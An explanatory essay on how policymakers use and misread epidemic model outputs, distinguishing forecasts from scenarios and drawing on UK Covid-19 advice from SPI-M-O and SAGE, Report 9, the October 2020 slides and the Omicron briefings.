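# How policymakers use and misread model-based forecasts

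## What is a model-based forecast, and how does it differ from a scenario?

A model-based forecast is a statement about the future derived from a quantitative model rather than from judgement alone. Governments request them for epidemics, floods, the economy and, in the last few years, the progress of artificial intelligence. A modeller feeds data and assumptions into the model to produce numbers such as daily hospital admissions for the next month. Officials use these numbers to plan capacity or compare policies. Much of what ministers receive as a forecast is actually a scenario, which describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. Epidemics illustrate the difference well because, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the UK government published both its modellers' results and its own explanations of how to read them.

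### What an epidemic model does

Most epidemic models divide a population into compartments. In the simplest, the SIR model, everyone is susceptible, infected or recovered. McCabe and Donnelly (2021), in *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface*, reviewed 53 much-cited Covid-19 studies from 2020. They found that the models broadly followed this pattern or added a fourth compartment for people who have caught the virus but are not yet infectious. Fifteen of the studies added compartments for hospital patients.

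People move between compartments by a fixed rule. Each day,

new infections = *b* × (number infected) × (share of the population still susceptible)

recoveries = *g* × (number infected)

where *b* is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everybody were susceptible, and *g* is the share of infected people who recover each day. Take a town of a million with 1,000 people infected, *b* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.1. On the first day about 300 people catch the disease and 100 recover, so the number infected rises from 1,000 to 1,200. Growth starts at about 20% a day and slackens as susceptible people run short. When only a third of the town is still susceptible, each infected person infects 0.1 others a day, recoveries balance new infections, and the epidemic turns. The modeller did not put the peak in by hand; it follows from the rule. Policy enters through *b*. If closing schools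 and offices halves people's contacts, *b* drops to 0.15 and early growth falls from 20% a day to 5%.

The numbers *b* and *g* are the model's parameters. Its structure is the choice of compartments and of the rule that connects them. The UK government's *Introduction to epidemiological modelling, October 2021* (2021) also distinguishes parameters from structure.

A statistical trend model fits a line or curve to past counts and extends it, without representing how infection spreads. Jianhong Wu's group at York University in Canada began this way in March 2020, with a linear regression that drew on data from Italy, where the epidemic was further along. By early April growth was no longer linear and the method had stopped working well, so the group switched to a transmission model, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness* (Nunes, Thommes and colleagues, 2024), a report of a modellers'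 workshop. Trend models need few assumptions, which suits them to short horizons. But a plain trend line has no equivalent of *b*, so a minister cannot use it to estimate the effect of closing schools.

### Forecasts, scenarios and their relatives

Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, call forecasts "unconditional predictions about the future" and scenario projections conditional ones. They acknowledge that both rest on assumptions, for instance about social behaviour. The two differ in how they handle uncertainty about those assumptions. A forecaster includes it in a single probability distribution for what will happen. A scenario modeller fixes a few conditions and reports a separate result for each, usually without estimating how likely the conditions are.

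The UK government's *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) instead separates forecasts from scenarios by how far ahead they look. It describes true forecasts, such as those for the weather, as looking only a few days ahead, and says the epidemic models produced scenarios because they looked months ahead. The distinction that Runge and colleagues draw is more useful, because a longer horizon is a good reason to expect a forecast to be poor but does not make it a scenario. A statement of what admissions will be in six months, with a very wide range around it, is still a forecast.

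A nowcast is an estimate of the present. In an epidemic, the present has to be estimated because infections take time to show up in the data. The UK's published estimates of R, the average number of people one infected person infects, reflected transmission two to three weeks earlier, according to *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of the UK government's technical report on the pandemic.

The word "projection" is used less consistently. The UK's epidemic modelling committee, SPI-M-O, used it for the path that admissions and deaths would follow over the next few weeks if current trends continued. These projections included the planned vaccine rollout but no future change in policy or behaviour, which makes them a kind of scenario. Economists sometimes use the word differently. In a post on the European Central Bank's blog, Ciccarelli, Darracq Pariès and colleagues (2025) write of "our central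 forecast, or baseline projection", treating the two terms as equivalent. An official who moves from a finance ministry to a health ministry could therefore mistake a projection for a forecast.

A reasonable worst case is a deliberately severe planning scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill, and the government puts the likelihood at 5–25% over five years. Such scenarios can rest on very pessimistic assumptions about how people respond. SPI-M's *Minutes 8 February 2024* (2024) describe an unmitigated pandemic, in which neither spontaneous changes in behaviour nor government interventions reduce transmission. That assumption is sensible for deciding how large a stockpile to hold,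 but it would be a strange basis for forecasting the most likely course of events.

A counterfactual is a scenario about the past. *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control* contains one for Santa Clara County in California, which ordered residents to shelter in place on 17 March 2020. The researchers fitted their model up to that date, then ran it forward with the order on its actual date, with the order a week later, and with the order plus testing and isolation of infected people. The difference between the first two runs is the model's estimate of the effect of a week's delay. Nobody can check that estimate directly, because the delay never happened. Modellers sometimes also use the word for futures they know will not happen. In December 2020, with vaccines approved and in production, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a group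 of modelling teams working with public health agencies, still ran a scenario without vaccination for comparison with the others.

### A worked example

Suppose a model projects 4,000 hospital admissions a day next month if the government brings in no new measures, and 800 a day if it brings them in. Both figures are scenarios. An official who asks the modeller what will actually happen is asking for a forecast.

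The model cannot supply the answer, because there is no cabinet in it. The modeller has to add a guess about politics. Say she thinks there is a 70% chance that ministers will act. The expected value, meaning the average over all the possibilities with each weighted by its probability, is then

0.7 × 800 + 0.3 × 4,000 = 560 + 1,200 = 1,760 admissions a day.

This expected value appears in neither scenario, and if the two scenarios are roughly right, nobody will observe it. It also changes with the modeller's estimate of the chance of action, even when nothing about the virus has changed. If the modeller puts that chance at 90%, the expected value is 1,120, and at 50% it is 2,400.

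Scenarios in general can be turned into a forecast this way, but Runge and colleagues set two conditions. Somebody must state how likely each scenario is, and the scenarios together must cover the full uncertainty about whatever drives the outcome. Modellers rarely set out to meet these conditions. Runge and colleagues reviewed the first 17 rounds of the US hub and classified none as designed for forecasting. In Britain, SPI-M-O declined to say how likely its scenarios were. Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London told the workshop that the committee did not make forecasts in the true sense, partly because the outcomes depended on behaviour, policy decisions and virus biology that lay outside its remit.

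A forecast of admissions has to include a guess about policy, and a scenario has to leave it out. Suppose a modeller is sure that ministers will act in the end, so she lowers her "no new measures" figure from 4,000 admissions a day to 1,760. The lower figure is more realistic, but it is useless for judging the measures, which now appear to prevent 960 admissions a day when in the model they prevent 3,200.

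Whether a person needs a forecast or a set of scenarios depends on what that person controls. A health minister deciding whether to act needs to compare the 4,000 and the 800, and does not need a modeller's estimate of how likely the minister is to act. A hospital manager does not control the government's decision, so the 70% chance of action is useful information. (Runge and colleagues make the same observation about vaccination advice, which is a choice for the agency that issues it and an unknown for a hospital.) Even so, the manager should not staff for the weighted average of 1,760, which is more than twice what the hospital will need if the government acts and less than half of what it will need otherwise.

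### Middles, ranges and track records

The expected value, the median and the mode are all correct ways to describe the middle of a forecast's distribution. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and the mode is the single most likely value. In the example, both are 800 because that outcome has a 70% probability, while the expected value is more than 1,600.

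A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%. The term can mislead because modellers also publish prediction intervals for scenarios. Full Fact's *How media reporting of modelling has shaped our understanding of the pandemic* (2021) cites British estimates of what would follow the easing of restrictions on 19 July 2021. SPI-M described modelling of this kind as "neither forecasts nor predictions", yet the estimates carried a "prediction interval". That interval gives the likely range of outcomes if the scenario's assumptions hold.

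Suppose the two scenarios have 95% intervals of 500 to 1,200 admissions (with measures) and 2,500 to 6,000 (without). The first interval doesn't allow for the 30% chance that the measures never come. An interval for the forecast would have to stretch from a little over 500 to somewhat under 6,000, yet hardly any outcomes would fall between about 1,200 and 2,500, the range that contains the 1,760.

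Coverage and calibration describe how well stated uncertainty has matched events. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the forecast intervals. If a forecaster issues a hundred 95% intervals, about 95 should contain the outcome, though real forecasters often fall short of this. High coverage alone is weak evidence of a good forecast, since an interval from zero to a million admissions will nearly always contain the truth. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, so even if the ministers in the example do nothing, the 70% may still have been a fair estimate.

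### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some of the uncertainty comes from the data. In February 2020 modellers had so little data that they used the outbreak on one cruise ship, the *Diamond Princess*, to estimate what share of infected people would need hospital treatment or die, and applied the results to Britain.

Some of the uncertainty in a forecast lies in the model's parameters. In December 2021, the models that British advisers considered assumed that the new Omicron variant was anywhere from as severe as the earlier Delta variant to a tenth as severe. A modeller can run the model many times with different values and report the spread of results, which also shows which parameters matter. Omicron infections were doubling about every two days, so, as the UK government explained, halving the variant's severity would have delayed the same rise in hospital admissions by only two days.

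The remaining source of uncertainty, and the hardest to deal with, is structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has the right form. A basic SIR model produces a single peak. If a new variant sets off a second wave, no choice of *b* and *g* will reproduce it, and no interval calculated within the model will account for it. Thorén and Gerlee (2024), in *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, argue that confidence intervals always depend on the choice of model and leave out both structural doubts and problems with the data. They add that the same amount of data estimates a few parameters more precisely than many, so a simple, rigid model tends to have narrower intervals than a flexible one, whether or not it is closer to the truth. A reader who takes a narrow interval as a sign of a good model may therefore favor the worse model.

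In its FAQ, the UK government described the interval around a scenario as one that "captures any and all uncertainty". If Thorén and Gerlee are right, that cannot be true. The government was more careful in its earlier introduction, where it explained that outcomes could fall outside the interval but were less likely to do so "under those conditions".

One partial remedy is an ensemble, a forecast or projection that combines several models. Thorén and Gerlee point to forecasts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected from different teams, all working from the same data. The stated certainty varied from team to team, and only the modelling assumptions could account for it. SPI-M-O combined at least three models, and often more than ten, for its estimates of R. Disagreement between models gives some idea of the structural uncertainty, though it cannot expose a mistake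 that all the modellers have made. That is a live worry. In McCabe and Donnelly's survey of people who had attended British scientific advisory groups and a few similar bodies, 79% thought that the different models generally rested on similar assumptions. (Only 46 of the 174 people they invited replied, so the figure is a rough one.)

### From modeller to public

In the British system, the modellers were mostly university researchers. They took their results to SPI-M-O, which reached a consensus and passed it to SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. SAGE's members, the advisers, considered the modelling alongside other scientific evidence. Officials drew on their advice when drafting options, and ministers decided. Practitioners such as hospital managers and public health officers then carried out the decision, and the public heard about it from press conferences and the news.

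Officials asked for scenarios, and many of the people McCabe and Donnelly surveyed reported that these conversations often went through the committee's secretariat, so the person who wanted the number and the person who produced it might never speak. At a seminar in April 2021, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch asked modellers to present results as "if X then Y" and to give both halves equal emphasis. In the worked example, the first half is "if the government brings in no new measures". That condition has to pass through a committee, an advisory group, a civil servant's summary and a minister's briefing before a journalist sees it, and it is much harder to remember than the figure of 4,000.

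## How do model results reach a decision, and what does each side expect?

During the pandemic, a British minister's question about closing schools usually passed through the civil service before it reached SPI-M-O, and the answer came back through SAGE and two senior advisers. Errors can enter at each step, including the first, and careful modelling cannot make up for a badly chosen question.

### The route through SPI-M-O and SAGE

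The process often began with a commission, a formal request for advice. In the first months most commissions came from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which supports the government's emergency committee. From May 2020 a Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office took over. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the public inquiry's report on political decision-making in the pandemic, found that some commissions were too narrow and others too vague. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told her that officials often asked for more detail than the evidence could support, and that requests to model very specific policies swamped SPI-M-O. Some departments bypassed the official channel and approached the committees directly. Advisers often had to clarify or rewrite a question before they could answer it, which cost time. (Much of SPI-M-O's research answered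 no commission at all, because members did their own analyses and brought them to meetings.)

Graham Medley, a professor at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, chaired the committee. In *A consensus of evidence*, a personal account from 2022, he writes that his first task was to work out what officials were asking and whether the modellers had the data and people to answer. Several university groups then worked on the problem with the same data and compared results. Members challenged one another's assumptions so regularly that "tell me why I'm wrong" became committee jargon, shortened to TMWIW.

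The members then agreed on a consensus statement. They supplied the science, but civil servants did most of the writing, for other civil servants to read. Medley considers the text of these statements more useful than the graphs because it explains which factors, such as vaccine coverage or a new variant, will determine the size of the next wave.

The statement then went to SAGE. Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, signed off SAGE's minutes and briefed the prime minister in person. Ministers had to weigh the science against economic, social and political considerations.

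Officials on SPI-M-O's secretariat knew that a result could easily lose its meaning along this route. *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025) reports that they agreed slide headings with the Cabinet Office in painstaking detail. They wanted a policymaker who read only the headings to understand what the slides implied. A heading such as "Without new measures, admissions could reach 4,000 a day" would meet that standard because it states the condition along with the number.

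Consensus also had a drawback, because SAGE's minutes recorded the agreed view and left out dissent. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that a single view gives policymakers too few options. Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness, but pointed out that he and Vallance described the range of opinion in their briefings and that officials could watch SAGE's debates. Neither helps a minister who has only the minutes. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, offered a stronger defence of consensus. He argued that a prime minister who hears several scientific opinions will ask his advisers which one to believe, and will end up following one person's view instead of one that many experts have tested.

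Hallett judged that consensus had worked on balance, and Medley told her that it delayed advice by two days at most. She still wanted future minutes to record how confident the group is and where the uncertainty comes from, which SAGE had done only occasionally. That seems right, since a minister can learn that the models' results differ without having to choose between experts.

Very little information travelled back from ministers to SAGE. James Rubin, who chaired SAGE's behavioural science group, said that its advice often seemed to vanish into "a black hole". Whitty and Vallance chose not to report ministers' discussions back to SAGE, which helped to keep politics out of the science. But it also meant that modellers could not find out which of their results ministers had used or misread.

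### Modelling without knowing the aim

Medley testified to the inquiry in October 2023 that the government had not told SPI-M-O what policies it was considering or what outcome it would count as a success, according to openDemocracy's *Government's pandemic modellers 'weren't given key policy information'*. This is a particular problem for epidemic models because "we cannot make a policy-neutral model". A modeller who doesn't know the government's plans has to invent some, since even a "do nothing" run assumes a policy.

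These guesses affected which options the committee examined. John Edmunds, another modeller at the London School, told the inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdown in detail in early March 2020 because he did not know whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Such an omission is harder to detect than a wrong parameter. New data will eventually expose a bad estimate of how fast a virus spreads, but an option that nobody modelled does not appear in the results, and a minister may conclude that the scientists considered and rejected it.

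A SPI-M-O participant who attended 100 of the committee's 104 meetings told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that members thought their early purpose was to save lives and reduce cases, though nobody in government had clearly said so. The participant added that if ministers also wanted advice that took account of the wider economy, it would have helped to say that too.

Without an aim, a model cannot identify the best policy. Modellers call the formal version of an aim an objective function, which is the quantity that the policy should make as small or as large as possible. Suppose strict measures would lead to 1,000 deaths and cost £10 billion, while mild measures would lead to 3,000 deaths and cost £4 billion. One simple objective function is

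total harm = economic cost + *v* × (number of deaths)

where *v* is the sum that the government would spend to prevent one death. The strict measures cost £6 billion more and prevent 2,000 deaths, so the two policies do equal harm when *v* is £3 million. Above that figure the strict measures are better, and below it the mild ones are. A modeller can calculate the £3 million, but only somebody with the authority to make the value judgement can say which side of it the country is on. Medley writes that politicians are very reluctant to discuss such trade-offs openly, "for good reasons perhaps", so modellers produce an array of outputs and leave others to combine them.

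Officials had understandable reasons for keeping their distance from the modellers. A government may not want to reveal options it is still considering, and working closely with modellers invites suspicion. Some critics accused policymakers of bending SPI-M-O's evidence to suit a decision, while others accused the modellers of pushing the policies they liked. Medley replies that neither accusation is accurate and that the two are mutually exclusive, although different people could have done each at different times. His better argument is that consensus makes it hard for any one person, inside or outside government, to impose their preferences on the result.

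The situation improved around the turn of 2021. Hallett reports that the leader of the Covid-19 Taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings from December 2020, which gave the modellers a better idea of which policies were conceivable. According to Medley's evidence, they gathered that success now meant avoiding a major surge over the following six months. With that aim, they could give a usable answer, which was to lift restrictions in steps far enough apart to measure the effect of each. Matt Keeling of the University of Warwick called this the first real "marriage between science and policy".

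### How other countries organised it

The UK started with an unusually large number of epidemic modellers. Hadley and colleagues interviewed 15 modellers and 12 advisers or policymakers in 13 countries and jurisdictions to compare the UK with countries that organised the work differently. In Hong Kong, Japan and Peru, a single team did the modelling, so there was no second model to check its results against. South Africa's small teams divided the questions between them, so they also had no second model to check each answer against. Kenya, New Zealand and the UK had several teams that could work on the same question, and a committee of modellers to compare the answers. In South Korea and Uganda, the teams worked separately and sent their results straight to government, where non-modellers combined them.

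These countries also differed in how close the modellers were to government. In Canada, Colombia and Peru, the main team worked inside it. Elsewhere, most modellers worked at universities, and someone had to explain their work to policymakers. In France and Kenya a senior modeller did this, while Britain relied on SPI-M-O's other chair, a government scientist, and on a secretariat of civil servants with modelling experience.

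Hadley and colleagues found no best system, although they suspect isolated teams are ineffective. People's experiences depended more on how many teams there were and how close they were to government than on a country's region or wealth. These are the impressions of about two people per country, and in five of the 13 countries the researchers heard from only one side. They also excluded countries whose governments made little or no use of models, so their study can't show what persuades a government to use modelling.

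For *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 143 people online from September 2024 to March 2025. The respondents who had taken part in policy discussions came from 46 countries. The researchers also interviewed 13 people and analysed 11 of the interviews. Respondents most often received results on the projected effect of interventions (65%), the epidemic peak (64%) and prevalence, the share of people infected at a given time (62%).

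People in rich and poor countries differed in what made them trust a forecast. In high-income countries, 72% of respondents said an explicit statement of uncertainty gave them confidence, compared with 34% in lower-middle-income countries and 23% in low-income ones. Interviewees in poorer countries put more weight on who had produced the forecast and whether they could talk to an expert about it. Some described active resistance to models from abroad, which they saw as imposed without consultation and disconnected from local data.

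The survey's abstract misreports how many respondents said that colleagues did not understand the modelling methodology. It gives 47% in low- and lower-middle-income countries and 3% in high-income countries. In the detailed results, the shares were 32% in low-income countries, 22% in lower-middle-income countries and 15% in high-income countries. The 3% is the share of high-income respondents who said that they themselves did not understand it. The matching shares for the two poorer groups were 21% and 26%, which add up to 47%, but percentages from separate groups can't be added this way. Pooling the respondents in those two groups gives about 25% for either question. The gap between poorer and high-income countries is therefore large for respondents' own understanding (25% against 3%) and much smaller for what they reported about colleagues (25% against 15%).

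Even the corrected figures are rough. Only 19 respondents worked in low-income countries, many people dropped out before the later questions, and the researchers recruited largely through professional networks, which probably brought in people who already knew modellers. The researchers acknowledge that the survey may not capture the views of politicians, who are the last to receive the results.

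### Choosing, understanding and justifying

Officials use models to choose between options, to understand a problem, and to justify a decision they've already made. The same graph can serve all three purposes, so people can easily switch from one to another without noticing.

The most straightforward use of a forecast is to choose between options. Christen and colleagues' interviewees described using forecasts to decide where to put treatment centres in Malawi and how to deploy ambulances in Madagascar. One policymaker told them that the question was often yes-or-no, such as whether to order more tests, and that detailed point estimates mattered less. Even a quite inaccurate model can be good enough for such a decision if the answer is the same across the plausible range.

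A model can also improve understanding without pointing to a decision. In early 2021 SPI-M-O's evidence was that another wave was highly likely, but that its effect on hospitals was very uncertain because it depended heavily on vaccines and future variants. Ministers could see from this what to watch. Around the same time, government departments received a "toy model", a much simplified epidemic model meant to teach officials how infections spread and help them ask better questions. The Treasury modified it. Angela McLean, SPI-M-O's co-chair, and Ben Warner, an adviser to the prime minister, raised concerns about the changes and the risk that officials would use a teaching aid to make decisions.

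Using models to justify decisions causes the most trouble. In autumn 2020 the British government used draft reasonable worst-case scenarios as part of its public case for a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, the press and some politicians blamed the modellers for failed predictions. Hadley and colleagues asked many of their interviewees about their biggest mistake with modelling, and the answers included using worst-case scenarios to justify action in public and treating models as the primary reason for a lockdown. British ministers had already encouraged this view of models by saying that they were "following the science", or something similar, at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett concluded that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for their decisions.

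Ministers owe the public their reasons, and they can legitimately use a model to explain a decision. An Icelandic health official told Christen and colleagues that a university team's epidemic curves helped to justify a rapid expansion of intensive care. But if the government would have expanded intensive care whatever the curves looked like, the model did not contribute to the decision, and presenting it as the reason misleads people about how the government decided.

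It can be hard to tell these uses apart even years later. During Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the government ordered the slaughter of livestock on farms next to infected ones, a policy that epidemic models strongly influenced. Veterinary critics later argued that the data behind the models were poor and that the epidemic had begun to decline before the policy took effect. Modellers answered that rapid culling had made the epidemic smaller and shorter. The argument is partly about what would have happened without the neighbouring culls, and the evidence for that comes largely from the kind of model in dispute. Medley, who co-wrote an assessment of the 2001 modelling, cites that assessment to support a different complaint, that models in past epidemics informed immediate, tactical decisions and not long-term strategy.

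### What each side wants and fails to get

Policymakers generally want a quick answer about the options they are considering, preferably with a single best estimate. Modellers want a clear question, good data, enough time and a reader who will not ignore the uncertainty in the result. Each side tends to see the other as the obstacle. Keeling told the inquiry that politicians often asked questions far beyond the scope of any model, and that modellers often struggled to communicate the subtleties. Vallance's private notes from July 2020 record that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, could not grasp doubling times, the number of days an epidemic takes to double in size. A graph of rising infections is very hard to interpret without that concept, because the curve looks flat until shortly before it rises steeply.

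A small survey suggests that modellers and the people who used their models had little direct contact even before Covid-19. *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of 39 American public health practitioners. About 46% used models in their work, but only 21% communicated directly with the people who made them.

The most consequential omission from the British advice was an estimate of the economic cost of restrictions. This was outside the remit of SAGE and SPI-M-O, and there was no economic equivalent of SAGE. The Treasury analysed some individual measures, such as the effect of school closures on parents' ability to work, but it did not estimate how many jobs or how much output would be lost with a lockdown or without one. In September 2020 a briefing paper for the chancellor called a proposed short lockdown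 "catastrophic" for the economy without analysing the economic damage from letting infections rise. A month later Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the inquiry that too much was unknown, especially about how people would behave, and that a single model of the epidemic and the economy was unworkable. Epidemic modellers faced much the same uncertainty about behaviour, but they responded by running scenarios. Hadley and colleagues heard that modellers in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Peru did some work on costs or trade-offs. In New Zealand, the modelling group analysed the trade-offs of isolation policies and linked its work to the Treasury's economic models. Interviewees said no such costing took place in Britain, Colombia or France.

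Academic publishing can also remove the burdens of a policy from the evidence. Epidemic Forecasting (EpiFor), a research team with a base at Oxford, estimated how much various restrictions reduced transmission. The team says the first version of its paper also included an online survey of how much people minded each restriction, for instance two weeks of closed bars compared with two months of compulsory masks. A government could have used the two parts together to weigh each measure's benefit against its burden. The team found this version hard to publish. Reviewers could attack the apparent subjectivity of the burden estimates, the use of economic methods in an epidemiology paper and the way the survey measured preferences, so the researchers cut the cost-benefit analysis. They could probably have published the full version in a lesser journal, but thought it would have had much less impact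 there.

This is only one side's account, and there are good reasons to criticize an online survey of preferences. Still, the incentive this account describes is bad for policy. A journal can reasonably prefer the most defensible part of an analysis, but a minister who receives only that part must still put some value on the burden, and will probably do so with less care than went into the survey.

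### Remedies and the evidence for them

One popular remedy is to place modellers inside the government teams that use their work. McLean arranged for two SPI-M-O members to join the Covid-19 Taskforce part-time, and from January 2021 she often attended its meetings to answer questions. SPI-M-O also wrote explanatory documents for ministers. Hallett credits these efforts but found that misunderstandings persisted throughout the pandemic. In California, the state health department has built up its own modelling work, and the Center for Health Security's *June Summer Series 2026* (2026) records that the department added health economics in 2025. This appears to fill the gap in the British advice, but the source only lists activities and does not show whether decisions improved.

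Christen and colleagues also recommend embedding. Their survey gives some indirect support, because direct contact with modellers was among the most common reasons for confidence in a forecast. The share of respondents who gave this reason ranged from 46% in low-income countries to 92% in upper-middle-income ones. But policymakers can be confident in a forecast without understanding it, and one who knows and likes the modeller might well trust a bad forecast more than he should.

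The case for framing questions jointly is somewhat stronger, because Britain worked both with and without it during one epidemic. In the summer of 2020 officials set up a new process to sort and track requests for advice, and in December the taskforce began attending meetings. Medley, Keeling and Vallance all say that the exchange improved. But by early 2021 the modellers also had a year of data and practice, and vaccines had given the government a clearer way out of the epidemic, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better questions. The witnesses were also describing a system they had worked in.

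The government's formal reply to Hallett largely leaves this part of her findings unaddressed. She had called for clear commissioning channels, screening of requests and a better explanation of the government's objectives to its advisers, but did not include these among her 19 formal recommendations. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (March 2026) concentrates on the 19 and says that officials have passed her other findings to policy teams "for consideration". It commits the government to refreshing its register of experts during 2026 and to reviewing advisers' terms and support by 2027. It also cites a crisis manual, updated in April 2025, that gives more detail on how to consider scientific and technical advice. These changes should make it easier to assemble a good committee, but they do not ensure that anyone will tell the committee what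 the government is trying to achieve.

Funding may matter as much as procedure. New Zealand had one of the closest relationships between modellers and government in Hadley and colleagues' study, yet by the time of the interviews it had failed to find long-term funding, and both its formal modelling committee and South Africa's had closed. Modellers and officials would then have to build working relationships again in the next emergency. Medley doubts that governments will work out a long-term strategy in the first weeks of an epidemic, and wants them to settle the broad questions beforehand. Simulation exercises could also supply better evidence about the remedies. Christen and colleagues suggest studying how people use forecasts during exercises such as the World Health Organization's Polaris, where researchers could watch officials interpret a result instead of asking them to remember it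 four years later.

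## Why are scenarios taken for forecasts?

Hallett concluded that ministers "failed to grasp the distinction between model-based forecasts and scenario modelling". In her terms, they treated answers to "what if" questions as answers to "what will" questions. Explanatory documents and seconded modellers did not clear up this confusion. Whitty told her that scenarios "were not presented as predictions, but they were often interpreted as predictions".

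If Whitty is right, the fault lies with the readers rather than the advisers. But the witnesses Hallett quotes on this point are mostly scientific advisers and modellers, whom the press had blamed for failed predictions. She also uses the disputed word herself when she defines a reasonable worst case as "a prediction" of the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures. Three British episodes show what the advisers presented to people.

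### Report 9 and the 510,000 deaths

In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, estimated how many people Covid-19 would kill if nobody did anything about it. The philosopher James Nguyen examines their paper, Report 9, in *Confidence in Covid-19 models* (2024). According to Nguyen, the model was originally built for influenza and simulates individual people. Each simulated person has an age, a household and sometimes a school or workplace, and can catch the virus from contacts in those places. Some of the infected then need a hospital bed or die, in proportions that depend on age.

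The team represented policies by changing how much contact people had in the model. Under household quarantine, for instance, everyone who lives with a symptomatic person stays at home for 14 days. The team assumed that half of households would comply, and that their members would have 75% fewer contacts in the community and twice as many within the household.

In the model, about 510,000 people died in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no policies and no spontaneous change in behaviour. These figures left out any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. The team assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic. When they varied that number between 2.0 and 2.6, the British total ranged from about 410,000 to 550,000 over two years.

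The team called it unlikely that there would be no controls or changes in behaviour, but also wrote that in an unmitigated epidemic "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths". The government web page that hosts the report has a notice telling readers not to interpret the results as a forecast. In the slides that accompanied the report, Nguyen found no such warning and no mention that the numbers came from a simulation.

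SPI-M-O's own advice was more careful. Its consensus statement drew on Report 9 and three other modelling papers, and it expressed its conclusions in words. The committee judged that isolating cases and their households and shielding the vulnerable was "very unlikely" to keep critical care from being overwhelmed. Adding general social distancing and school closures would "likely" control the epidemic if the measures stayed in place for a long time. Nguyen credits the committee with turning several models' outputs into claims about the actual country, but complains that the statement didn't mention models or explain how the members had got from the outputs to the claims.

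Britain locked down about a week after SAGE considered the report, so the assumptions behind its figure of 510,000 deaths no longer held. Critics nonetheless compared the figure with the actual death toll and called it a failed prediction. Early press coverage was better. A March 2020 headline in the *Sun* gave the government's figure as 260,000 deaths "without drastic measures". Full Fact criticises the headline for presenting a model's output as a type of forecast, and it was alarming and too precise, but it did include the condition. People seem to have dropped the condition later, when they looked back at the number already knowing what had happened.

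### The slide of 31 October 2020

On 31 October 2020 Whitty and Vallance presented slides just before Boris Johnson announced new national restrictions for England. One slide showed several possible paths for daily deaths over the winter, the highest reaching about 4,000. The Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown* records that the slide's title described the curves as "early working analysis" and ended with "if no changes in policy or behaviour". So Whitty has a point, because the slide stated the assumption plainly.

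The figure assumed no change in policy, but that condition was dropped over the weekend. By 2 November the *Daily Mail* was calling the figure an "apocalyptic forecast" that could be five times too high, in an article listed with the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Extract of charts capturing UK mortality rates and Covid-19 hospitalisation*. New restrictions began on 5 November, so nobody could learn what the winter would have been like with no change in policy.

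Some critics of the slide may have had a valid objection. Critics can check a scenario's first few weeks, before any policy changes, against the data as they would a short forecast. If the curve is already far too high, the modeller cannot blame the error on a change in policy. To make that check, outsiders needed to know when the modellers had run the models and on what assumptions. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* criticised the government for not sharing the data and assumptions behind the reasonable worst-case scenario transparently, even though Johnson had referred to it in public. The government published the sources for the slides three days late.

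A mistake on a different slide, which projected hospital admissions over the next six weeks, added to the confusion. Officials later cut the slide's upper limit from 9,000 admissions a day to 6,000 but left the central estimate unchanged. A minister told the House of Lords that the chart had contained a "presentational error" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 9th November 2020*, 2020). The correction did not concern the figure of 4,000 deaths, but people who heard that the government had revised its lockdown charts could hardly be expected to know which one had changed.

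Ten days before the press conference, SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020) reported that infections, hospital admissions and deaths in England were already exceeding the official reasonable worst case, which the draft curves were meant to replace. People who knew that this worst case had been too optimistic had some reason to take the next one as a guide to what was coming.

### Omicron and the missing likelihoods

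In December 2021 ministers had to decide whether to add to England's Plan B measures, which included masks and working from home. A government briefing, since published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, gave SPI-M's consensus on what would happen under Plan B alone. Infections would peak at 600,000 to 2 million a day, hospital admissions at 3,000 to 10,000 a day and deaths at 600 to 6,000 a day. The briefing listed the uncertain assumptions, including how severe Omicron was and how well vaccines worked against it. It did not give the probability that deaths would peak near 600 rather than 6,000.

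That omission led to a public argument. Fraser Nelson, then the editor of *The Spectator*, a magazine sceptical of further restrictions, questioned Graham Medley on Twitter. Nelson reports in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* that JP Morgan analysts had noticed an important assumption in a study from Medley's university, which treated Omicron as being as deadly as the earlier Delta variant. Evidence from South Africa suggested that Omicron was milder, and Nelson asked why the modellers had not also shown a milder scenario.

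In the version printed by The Spectator Australia, Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model." He added that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations where they had to make a decision. Nelson asked what the point of modelling was if it left out how likely the scenarios were.

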